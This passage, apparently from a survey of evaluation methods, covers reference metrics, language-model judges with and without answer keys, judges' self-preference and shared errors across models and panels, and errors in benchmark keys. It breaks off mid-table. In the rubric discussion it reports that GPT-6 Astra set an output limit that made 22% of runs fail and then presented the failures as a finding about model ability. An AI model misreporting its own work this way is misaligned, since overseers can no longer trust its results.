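The reversal of 2025 had disappeared for the leading judges, but better models may not be the only reason, because the languages and the segment-level measure had also changed. The new measure correlates the score differences that the method and the human raters give to pairs of translations, so it accounts for the size of each difference as well as its direction. Within the 2026 results, however, the leading judges beat chrF by a wide margin on individual translations and a narrow one on whole systems. The older Llama judge was behind chrF on both, so advice to use a judge model is incomplete unless it specifies which one.

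Model size may matter less than it did. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report in *CompactQE* that when open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are asked to list errors and suggest corrections as well as give a score, they beat traditional neural metrics at ranking translation systems without a reference.

### Choosing a reference and a metric

For a fixed budget, one reference for each item in a large test set is usually better than several for each item in a small one. When Papineni and colleagues kept only one reference per story, chosen at random from four translators' versions, their five systems stayed in the same order. They recommended using single references only if they come from more than one translator. Extra references help more if a system's good answers might use quite different wording, but a second translator with the same habits adds little. A paraphrased reference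 is better for using BLEU to compare strong systems, but linguists must be paid to rewrite it, and the scores are much lower and can't be compared with published ones.

The choice between overlap metrics and trained metrics depends mostly on what is being compared. BLEU and chrF take little compute and their scores are easy to explain, so they are useful for checking successive versions of one system. They are a bad way to choose between a system that translates literally and one that rephrases. Trained metrics penalize rephrasing less, but they are less reliable in languages and subjects missing from their training data, and tuning a system to them can more easily inflate its scores.

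Small score differences can mislead with any of these methods. From the WMT25 data, Lavie and colleagues estimated that a BLEU gap of about 0.9 points out of 100 has an 80% chance of being statistically significant, meaning that it would hold up on a different sample of sentences. The gap must be 3.0 points for there to be an 80% chance that human raters would also find a significant difference. A gain of one or two BLEU points can therefore be statistically significant without being an improvement that people notice.

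A reference helps most when the method using it is weak. COMET-22 and COMETKiwi-22 were trained on the same ratings, but only COMET-22 uses references. At system level in WMT25, COMET-22 scored 0.709 and COMETKiwi-22 scored 0.526. The gap was smaller for MetricX-25, a much larger trained metric, which scored 0.727 with references and 0.681 without. It was smaller still for TASER, the judge built on o3, which scored 0.846 with references and 0.833 without. At segment level TASER's gap was larger (0.549 to 0.499), but much of it probably had another cause, because the version designed for references also did better on the two language pairs that had no references.

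A good human reference is still worth having when judge models handle the language badly or the only affordable judge is a small one. With a strong judge and a widely spoken language, the money may be better spent on human ratings of a sample, to check whether the judge is reliable. If the best systems already translate better than the person who wrote the reference, leaving the reference out may improve the ranking of systems.

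Relying on a single reference is a bigger problem for summaries than for translations. Two translators must convey the same content, but two people summarising a long report can reasonably choose different facts, and a summary that picks facts the reference left out will score badly however well it is written. The traditional metric for summaries is ROUGE, which reverses BLEU by measuring how much of the reference's wording appears in the system's output. On the drug example, its single-word version gives the false sentence 5/6 and the true paraphrase 1/6. Callison-Burch and colleagues warned that overlap scores for summaries could inherit BLEU's weaknesses.

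## Using a model as the judge, with and without an answer key

Using language models to grade answers spread quickly after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* in 2023. In their test, MT-Bench, a language model grades other models' answers to two-part questions on subjects from mathematics to travel writing. Zheng and colleagues found that the judges had trouble grading maths, reasoning and code. The judges agreed with people more often when the prompt included a reference answer, even one that a model had written.

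### What the judge sees and what it returns

A program sends the judge a prompt containing instructions, the question, the answer or answers to grade and, if there is one, the answer key. The judge may write its reasoning first, but it must end with a verdict in a fixed format that the program can read. In single grading, the judge marks one answer "correct" or "incorrect", or sometimes gives it a mark on a scale. The tested model's score is the share of its answers marked correct, or its average mark. In pairwise grading, the judge compares two models' answers to the same question and picks the better one. Each model's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

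The judge's instructions settle many borderline cases. OpenAI wrote a widely used set of them for SimpleQA, its test of short factual questions. The judge should ignore capitalization, grammar and word order, and should accept a hedged answer if it contains everything in the key and nothing that contradicts it. If the key is 120k, 115k and 124k are correct, 113k is incorrect, and "around 100k" counts as not attempting the question. An answer can leave out whatever the question already implies, so "San Francisco" is enough when the question asks for a city and the key is "San Francisco, California". The rules define an incorrect answer as one that contradicts the key, and they don't cover what to do if the key is wrong.

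### Grading questions that the judge can't answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much judges depend on having an answer key in *No Free Labels*. They took 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and worked with business and finance experts to write 160 more, which took about an hour each. Six language models answered all 200 questions. Three analysts who could see the correct answers then labelled each of the 1,200 responses as correct, incorrect or not sure. The researchers dropped the responses without a clear verdict, which left 1,036.

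Five of the six models then served as judges. Because each judge had also taken the test, the researchers could compare its grading on questions it had answered correctly with its grading on questions it had got wrong. The table shows Cohen's kappa between judge and analysts for three of the judges, when each had to choose between a correct and an incorrect response:

| Judge | Its own answer was | No key | Its own answer as the key | Human-written key |
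|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Phi-4 | right | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Phi-4 | wrong | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |

Without a key, kappa was roughly half as high, or lower, on questions the judge had got wrong than on those it had got right. Giving the judge its own answer as a key raised kappa a lot when that answer was right. When the answer was wrong, kappa fell below its level without a key, although the samples are too small to be sure the fall is real.

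The last column shows that, with a correct key, GPT-4o graded the questions it had answered incorrectly almost as well as the others. This suggests that its main difficulty was finding the right answer rather than comparing two answers. Those questions may also be harder to grade, but that is probably a small part of the explanation.

This weakness may not show in an overall figure. GPT-4o answered about 70% of the questions correctly, so its average as a judge mostly reflects questions it could answer. Its verdicts are least reliable on the hardest questions, which are often those a tester needs to separate strong models.

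The key must be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. The researchers tried using GPT-4o's answers as the key, on questions where people had confirmed that those answers were correct. Kappa was 0.61, against 0.69 with human-written keys, and the difference was not statistically significant. A tester can therefore save money by having a model draft the key and paying experts to check it. The check is essential. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One of them gives the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as zero instead of 3, because GPT-4 lost a minus sign.

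A good key can also compensate for a weaker judge, at least in single grading. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, reached a kappa of 0.63 with human-written keys, while the much stronger GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own answers as keys. But in pairwise grading, GPT-4o stayed ahead, by 0.64 to 0.56. A key is of little use when the grading method only measures overlap in wording. When the researchers chose whichever response had the higher BLEU score against the human-written key, kappa was 0.02, compared with 0.87 for the best judge with the same keys.

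### When the key is wrong

Krumdick and colleagues also put mistakes in some of the keys. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa fell to 0.21, well below the 0.46 with no key and the 0.50 with a key from an unrelated question. The judges were mostly failing right answers for contradicting the key. In a few cases, a judge noticed the mistake and passed the right answer.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied this conflict using about 3,450 factual questions and 13 judges. The researchers replaced each correct key with a false one in two ways. A random swap used an answer of the same type from another question, so the number of University of California campuses changed from 10 to 126. A plausible swap used a mistake that a person might make, which GPT-5 supplied. For example, the key for "Iceland is made up of a series of" changed from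 "volcanoes" to "glaciers". The researchers kept only swaps that conflicted with the judges' own answers.

Each judge then graded four combinations of key and answer:

| Key | Answer | Verdict that follows the key |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | Correct |
| Original | False | Incorrect |
| Swapped | True | Incorrect |
| Swapped | False, but matches the key | Correct |

Lee and colleagues calculated how often verdicts followed each type of key, and their main measure is the gap between the two rates. With random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o followed the original keys 98.5% of the time and the swapped keys 49.8% of the time, a gap of 48.7 points. GPT-5 followed the original keys 97.6% of the time and the swapped keys 95.3% of the time, a gap of 2.3 points. The gap was smaller with plausible swaps, which GPT-4o followed 77.1% of the time.

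A figure near 50% can come from very different behaviour, as the pass rates for individual pairings show. These are for random swaps on SciQ:

| Judge, with a false key | Passed the true answer | Passed the false answer that matched the key |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.2% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.9% | 30.3% |
| Qwen 3 4B, thinking version | 76.0% | 92.7% |

GPT-5 followed the key. GPT-4o in effect passed an answer only if it agreed with both the key and the model's own judgment, so it failed nearly everything. Llama tended to overrule the key, while the small Qwen model usually passed an answer that agreed with either the key or its own judgment.

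Lee and colleagues count every departure from the key as a failure. That is reasonable if the tester has information the judge lacks, such as a fact that changed after the judge's training ended. But if the aim is to measure accuracy and the key may contain mistakes, a judge that always follows the key will fail correct answers that differ from it and pass wrong answers that repeat its mistakes. When a judge overrules the key, its own answer becomes the reference, and that answer may also be wrong. The experiment tested overruling under favorable conditions, because every swapped key was false.

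The earlier example of a 1,000-question test with 100 mistakes in its key shows how much the judge's behaviour can matter. Model X answered everything correctly. Model Y got 110 questions wrong, and on 60 of them it gave the same wrong answer as the key. The next table applies the pass rates from SciQ to the 100 questions with wrong answers in the key, and assumes the judge grades the other 900 perfectly.

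| Judge | Mistakes in the key | Marks for X | Marks for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Plausible | 904 | 931 |
| GPT-4o | Plausible | 906 | 908 |
| GPT-4o | Random | 915 | 881 |

GPT-5 is by far the better judge on Lee and colleagues' measure, but it scores Y, the less accurate model, well above X. GPT-4o ranks the two correctly only when the key's mistakes are absurd. Even then, it does so mainly by denying Y marks for errors Y shares with the key, and it gives X few of the marks X deserves. Mistakes in real keys are more likely to be plausible, and a judge may share some of them, which would leave it no basis for overriding the key.

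Several results suggest that the judges' own beliefs caused the problem. The gap almost disappeared when the swapped key was an answer the judge itself had given. The gap was larger for facts that never change, which a model is likely to have learned firmly, than for fast-changing ones.

Better instructions helped only partly. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to rely solely on the key, even if the key differed from its own knowledge, the gap for random swaps on SciQ shrank from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step widened the gap to 66.2. In one case, the question was about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the swapped key was "Bing Russell". The judge wrote that the correct answer was Shere Khan and marked an answer that matched the key as wrong. But models trained to reason before they answer did better than their ordinary versions. Qwen 3 30B followed the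 randomly swapped SciQ keys 49.3% of the time, while its thinking version did so 85.2% of the time.

### When there is no key

When the judge's own view is the reference, the formulas for answer keys still roughly apply, but r is now the share of questions the judge gets right. A judge that gets 80% of questions right will tend to fail a better model's correct answers on the other 20%, and to pass answers with the mistakes it would make itself.

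The situation is slightly better than this, because checking an answer can be easier than finding one. Someone who can't solve an equation may still be able to check a proposed solution by substituting it. A judge that only compared each response with its own answer would reject every right response to a question it had got wrong, so its kappa on those questions would be zero or less. In Krumdick and colleagues' single-grading test without a key, the five judges' kappas on such questions were between 0.07 and 0.26. Either the judges could recognise some right answers they had not produced, or some of their own wrong answers were slips on questions they could usually answer.

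A judge can be consistent and still biased, so rerunning it to see whether its verdicts stay the same, as testers often do, isn't enough. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent, but its verdicts wouldn't depend on the quality of the answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) show the problem in *Reliability without Validity*, using about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges that compared pairs of answers from three existing test sets. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent of the judges they tested for repeatability, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it was also the most sensitive to the order of the answers. Every pair appeared in both orders, so each position should have won half the time, but one position won about 69% of the time. The usual remedy, which Krumdick and colleagues used, is to run each comparison in both orders and count it as a tie if the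 verdict changes.

A judge can also be good at predicting which answers people prefer but bad at recognising which are correct. The labels in MT-Bench record people's preferences, while those in another of the test sets, JudgeBench, record which answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. The judges' kappas on MT-Bench ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51, so small differences there produce large changes in rank. On JudgeBench they ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Some judges are evidently good at recognising correct answers, but a tester who wants to measure correctness should choose a judge by its results on a test of correctness.

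Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are, citing a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench but a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance agreement, their explanation for the difference, accounts for only part of it. They describe the three possible labels (first answer better, second answer better, tie) as balanced, which makes chance agreement about one third, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/0.67, or about 0.78. The rest of the difference probably arises because the 85% leaves out pairs that people labelled as ties, while kappa seems to include them. The advice to report kappa is still sound, provided both figures cover the same comparisons.

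### Whether judges favour their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers more highly than they deserve. Krumdick and colleagues found that, on average, judges passed a larger share of their own incorrect responses than of other models', whatever kind of key they had. The difference was especially large when judges had no key or used their own answer as the key, and a human-written key reduced it.

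A judge model's preference for its own answers may be justified, because a strong model's answers are often better. In the same study, GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, while the other five models scored between 35% and 52%. A fair judge would favour GPT-4o on those questions, so a preference by GPT-4o for its own answers would not by itself be evidence of bias.

Counting only incorrect responses deals with that objection but leaves another. A judge's own incorrect responses are all to questions it got wrong, while other models' incorrect responses include many to questions it can answer, and it will catch those more easily. The judge would therefore pass more of its own mistakes even if it couldn't recognise its own writing. To isolate favouritism, a researcher would have to compare the judge's verdicts on its own wrong answers with its verdicts on the same wrong answers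 from other models.

The remedy depends on the cause. If a judge favours its own style, rewriting all the answers in a neutral style before grading might help. If it misses a mistake because it would make the same one, rewriting won't help. The tester then needs a correct answer key or a different judge, though even a judge from another developer may share many of the model's errors.

In a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, described in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), greater capability did not reduce judges' preference for their own output and sometimes increased it. Comparing that output with human work of a known standard could show whether the preference is deserved. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its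 employees. If one of these models, acting as judge, preferred its own output on those tasks to work that did meet the standard, quality couldn't justify the preference.

Self-preference is sometimes small. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), models with different trained characters graded the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. The size of self-preference seems to depend on the task, so a tester comparing several models should avoid using any of them as the only judge.

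### Choosing how to grade

If there is a key, the tester has to decide what the judge should do when it disagrees with the key. Letting the judge overrule the key often makes the grading worse. Suppose the key is right on 95% of 1,000 questions, the judge's own answers are right on 90%, and their errors are independent. Overruling would correct about 45 of the key's 50 mistakes but introduce about 95 new ones on questions where the key is right. If errors are independent, overruling improves the grading only when the judge is more accurate than the key.

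Scoring works better when the judge follows the key and flags suspected errors separately. In the example, an expert would then review at most 145 flagged questions instead of all 1,000, and would find at least 45 of the 50 mistakes. The expert would still need to check a random sample of the rest, because the judge can't flag a mistake in the key if it makes the same one.

The cleanest way to do this is to call the judge twice. In one call it sees the key and decides only whether the answer matches. In the other it sees just the question and the answer, and decides whether the answer is correct. Separate calls keep the key from influencing the second verdict, and make it harder for a judge to combine the two standards as GPT-4o did. The pair of verdicts can be read like this:

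| Matches the key? | Correct, in the judge's view? | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The answer is right, or the key, model and judge share an error |
| Yes | No | The key and model share an error, or the judge is wrong |
| No | Yes | The answer is correct dissent, or the model and judge share an error |
| No | No | The answer is wrong, or it is correct dissent that the judge doesn't recognise |

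The published score should use the first verdict, and the tester should send the two middle rows to the expert. The tester should store both verdicts for every answer, along with the version of the key, the exact prompt, the judge's name and the date. The date matters because providers sometimes change a hosted model without announcing it, as Norman and colleagues point out. If the expert later corrects the key, the tester has to regrade only the affected questions. Even when the key is right, a judge may pass too many wrong answers, and correcting the score for that requires a sample of human verdicts.

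Before relying on a judge to follow the key, the tester can repeat Lee and colleagues' experiment on a small scale. The tester replaces perhaps 100 keys with plausible false ones, then has the judge grade two answers against each, one true and one that matches the false key. A judge that follows the key should fail nearly all of the true answers and pass nearly all of the matching ones. The tester should record these two rates separately, because a judge that fails everything and one that passes everything would have the same average.

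Some tasks have no single right answer but do have requirements that a good answer must meet. A rubric, which lists those requirements, suits these tasks better than an answer key. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, scored models' work on tasks such as graphic design and research planning against the rubric for human employees. The two best models met 65% of the items on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models' abilities. A rubric item requiring that the set-up support the conclusions could catch this mistake however the report was worded.

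Hong and colleagues note that a model may earn most of its marks on a rubric's easier items, so work that scores 65% may still be far from good enough. Because a rubric is still a reference, it can also miss the merits of an approach its author didn't foresee.

Where a computer can test the answer directly, an executable check is better than any of these. A tester can run a program on a set of inputs, substitute a number into an equation, or give a proof to a proof checker. Such a check accepts a right answer in any form, and works even if neither the tester nor a judge model could have produced the answer. An incomplete check can still pass a wrong answer, such as a program that fails only on an input nobody thought to include. But even a very partial check can expose a bad key. In the question about four stars, a program that rejected negative values would have caught −√2.

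## Testing whether the reference and the model make the same mistakes

A less accurate model can outrank a more accurate one by repeating more of the reference's mistakes. Agreement scores alone don't reveal how often this happens, but evaluators can estimate it by checking a modest number of answers for correctness.

### The test

1. Draw a random sample of questions and have experts establish the correct answers without seeing the reference's or the model's.
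2. Keep the questions that both the reference and the model got wrong.
3. Count how often the two gave the same wrong answer.
4. Compare that share with 1/(K − 1), the rate to expect if each chose independently and evenly among the wrong options of a K-option question.

In the earlier example of a four-option test with 1,000 questions, the key was wrong on 100. Model Y was also wrong on 80 of those, and it gave the same wrong answer as the key on 60 of the 80. That is 75%, compared with the 33% expected if it had chosen at random among the three wrong options.

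The tester can check a random 200 of the 1,000 questions. That sample would contain about 16 that both Y and the key got wrong, and Y would match the key on about 12 of them. If their errors were independent, 12 or more matches would occur in fewer than one in 1,000 such samples. A milder tendency to make the same mistakes is harder to detect, since eight or more matches out of 16 would occur by chance about one time in eight.

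The chance rate of 1/(K − 1) is often too low, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models and found that two models' wrong answers coincided up to 3.2 times as often as this rate predicts. They instead estimate the rate for each question from the other models' wrong answers. If those split 80%, 10% and 10% among three wrong options, two wrong answers will coincide 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of the time.

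Comparing with 1/(K − 1) shows whether the errors are independent, as the simplest formula for the agreement score assumes. Comparing with the other models shows whether this model shares more mistakes with the reference than they do, which could change the ranking. Two models may also agree because both tend to choose options in a certain position. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) lists this as one cause of false agreement. Shuffling the options separately for each model deals with this problem.

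Skipping the expert check can ruin the test. Suppose the reference is another model's answers, both models are 95% accurate with independent errors, and the tester marks them against a four-option key that is wrong on 5% of questions. Where the key is wrong, both models usually give the right answer, and the tester counts this as a shared mistake. When both models are marked wrong, they would give the same answer about 91% of the time, compared with 33% if the key were correct. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions that all 37 models tested got wrong according to the key, and on some of them all 37 chose the same option. The models may all share a misconception on those questions, or the key may be wrong.

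A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so if the reference and the model both get it wrong, they always match. The tester therefore has to check whether they get the same questions wrong, usually by measuring the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they fall on exactly the same questions. The same measure applies to judges that return "correct" or "incorrect".

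### Why agreement and kappa miss the problem

Y's agreement score of 93% comes from 87 points of right answers and six points of shared errors, but a different split could give the same total.

Cohen's kappa doesn't separate shared knowledge from shared mistakes either. On a multiple-choice test with four shuffled options, each letter is right about a quarter of the time, so the chance agreement that kappa subtracts is about 25% regardless of accuracy. If errors are independent, kappa is 0.75 for two models that are each 90% accurate and 0.22 for two that are each 60% accurate, a difference that comes entirely from shared knowledge.

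Goel and colleagues designed a measure of similarity, CAPA, that takes accuracy into account:

κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. For each question, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adds up the products, and then averages over questions. If only the final answers are available, c_obs is the ordinary agreement rate. The expected agreement, c_exp, comes from the independent-errors formula given earlier, using the average probability that each model gives to the correct option, or simply its accuracy if only final answers are available. CAPA is therefore zero for independent errors at any level of accuracy. These are the results for the two models in the example, treating the key as the other "model" and assuming that each letter is equally common:

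| | Agreement with the key | Cohen's kappa | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X (100% accurate) | 90% | 0.87 | 0 |
| Model Y (89% accurate) | 93% | 0.91 | 0.64 |

CAPA still needs checked answers, because it depends on the accuracy of both the reference and the model. It also assumes that wrong answers spread evenly over the options, so tempting wrong options push it above zero.

### How often language models share mistakes

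Kim and colleagues analysed three datasets: 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on Hugging Face's leaderboard; 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard; and 20 models' ratings of 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description. The 60% rate of matching wrong answers mentioned earlier comes from Helm. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

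Having the same developer raised the rate by about seven percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and two on Helm. Sharing an architecture added nearly eight points on the Hugging Face leaderboard; Helm had no consistent data on architecture. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate was about five points higher on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 13 or 14 points higher on Helm. So on Helm, two strong models from different companies would typically share more errors than two average models from the same company.

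Kim and colleagues also used the best model from each developer in place of the answer key. Scoring against these models overrated weaker models, especially those from the same developer, and underrated stronger ones. The researchers advise checking each pairing of judge and tested model against true answers, because a correction that works for one pairing may not work for another.

Goel and colleagues found a similar effect when judges graded free-text answers without a key. Nine judges marked 39 models on 8,707 questions, and the researchers calculated CAPA from a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). With accuracy held constant, the correlation between a model's similarity to the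 judge and its score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. Self-preference may be the extreme case of this, since a judge is most similar to itself. The study can't prove that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to the judge without also making it less capable.

Models' mistakes may be becoming more alike as models become more accurate. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. CAPA was higher in the more accurate bands. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Mistakes in the answer keys might explain part of it, and part of Kim and colleagues' results, because both studies relied on the benchmarks' own keys. When a key marks a right answer wrong, accurate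 models that give that answer appear to make the same mistake.

More recent models still share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### Why a panel of judges may not help

Using several judges seems an obvious remedy for the mistakes of one. If n judges have equally variable errors, with an average correlation of ρ between pairs, the variance of their average error is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times that of one judge. For independent judges it would be 1/n. The panel therefore provides as much evidence as this number of independent judges:

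effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five judges with ρ = 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent judges. Adding more judges can never raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges. Each judge decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the reference was the majority view of 100 people. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best judge and an average of about 67.5% for all nine. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Using the panel therefore gave some protection against picking a poor judge, but it was barely more accurate than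 using the best one.

Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if errors were independent. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But even on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the effective number was only 2.7.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models. The judges saw 400 pairs of responses and had to choose the better one in each:

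| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All of the above | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The effective number measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, but the panel with the lowest effective number had the most accurate majority vote. A tester who only maximised this number would add weak judges. But on a second dataset, about safety, the panel of eleven had the most accurate vote (71.3%), so the best choice of panel depends on the task.

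The effective number matters more for judging how certain a result is. Ten judges voting on 100 questions produce 1,000 votes, but not 1,000 independent observations. When Hossain and colleagues resampled such comparisons for one category of questions, 28% of them showed a statistically significant difference only if every vote counted as a separate observation. It is safer to combine the votes on each question and treat the question as one observation.

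Choosing judges from different developers helps only a little. In Kohli's panel, the error correlation averaged 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. Among Hossain and colleagues' six leading judges, the correlation was 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different developers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models. On a mix of subjects, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. On a harder test, it was 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them.

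Even a larger fall in correlation may achieve little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of judges deciding whether claims were true. If the judges wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, they both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false claims. Reducing the correlation between their mistakes, ρ, from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the rate of joint mistakes from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but using judges that accept only 15% of false claims lowers it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues observed the same fall in correlation when they paired models from different families, using simple classifiers that read a verdict from each model's internal activity. Joint mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and they rose slightly with another type of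 classifier.

An average correlation can also miss the cases that matter most. Chen tested 67 models on maths problems and found that all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, and a few of those might have faulty answer keys. Hossain and colleagues created a different failure by reversing the correct labels on pairs where judges with a strong position bias had favoured the worse response. The correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent, but its majority verdicts became less accurate.

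### Using the judges' consensus as the label

Some methods train judges to agree with one another. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models compare pairs of one another's answers and turned each judge's verdicts into ratings like those in chess. They then trained a small neural network to adjust the rating updates so that each judge's ratings moved towards the average across judges. The average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

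The method probably worked because the judges' biases differed. On one dataset, some judges overrated their own answers by as much as 90% and others underrated theirs by as much as 38%, so the biases partly cancelled out. Disagreement between judges also fell sharply, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the judges were trained to disagree less. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method could reinforce a bias most judges share, such as a preference for long answers, and could make an unusually good judge worse. If one judge is right and the other nine share a mistake, the training pushes the correct judge toward that mistake.

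### When checked answers are scarce

The shared-error test requires checked answers, which are scarcest where the reference is least reliable. If experts could easily establish those answers, they could have corrected the reference already. For questions near the limits of human knowledge, checking an answer may take hours, and the expert may have the same misconception as the person who wrote the reference. Testing only the questions that are easy to check doesn't solve this, because the reference and the model may share many more mistakes on the hard ones.

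A tester without checked answers can look for judges that behave differently. Tieman and Markou measured how well a file-compression program compressed two models' responses together, after adjusting for length and the characters used. Pairs whose responses had less structure in common tended to share fewer wrong answers on unrelated tests. The relationship was modest, but five-model panels chosen for this diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally capable panels.

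We can also detect some shared errors without knowing the truth. Gorbett and colleagues gave judges pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two judges each accept both claims, they have certainly made the same mistake. The rate of shared error is therefore at least the fraction of pairs where this happens.

But if both judges accept only the false claim, their verdicts look the same as if they had both accepted only the true one. Gorbett and colleagues prove that nobody can measure the rate of such errors from unlabelled verdicts alone, because swapping which claim is true would turn a shared error into a shared success without changing any verdict. In their tests of models' written verdicts, after correcting for a tendency to say "yes", contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending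 on the dataset. The check works worst on judges trained to be consistent, because they seldom contradict themselves even when they are wrong.

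## Re-examining disputed answers and correcting the score

A tester who doubts a score can have experts re-examine the answer key and fix its mistakes, or have them check a sample of answers and use the results to adjust the score. Either way, the main requirement is expert time, and how much is justified depends on how many mistakes the key is likely to contain.

### How often answer keys are wrong

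Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller drew wide attention to the problem in 2021 with *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used trained models to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, then paid crowdworkers to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, and at least 6% in ImageNet, a collection of photographs. These figures are minimums because the crowdworkers checked only the flagged labels.

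Recent audits of much harder tests have found more mistakes. Humanity's Last Exam, which contains the question about four stars, has been audited several times. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes an audit by the research organisation FutureHouse. Using human review and AI analysis, FutureHouse judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers to be wrong or misleading, based on published literature. The exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully verify the answer.

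Phan and colleagues, who created the exam, ran their own audits. Experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% of questions overall and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. If one dissenting expert had been enough to reject an answer, the 18% would have been 25%, so the number of objections required may explain part of the difference from FutureHouse's figure.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution. Several leading models also made eight attempts at each question, and in-house experts reviewed all the evidence. They kept 668 questions unchanged. For another 1,143, two teams independently proposed repairs and an in-house expert decided the final version. The other 689 are labelled "uncertain" because the auditors couldn't establish whether the question and answer were valid.

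Many repairs changed only the worked solution, which has no effect on scores, so 1,143 is not the number of wrong answers. For most of the models tested, the gain across all text-only questions was about 26% of the gain on questions whose wording or answer had changed. This implies that about a quarter of the text-only questions had such changes, some of which only fixed notation.

The table gives accuracy, in percent, for five of the models before and after the repairs:

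| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
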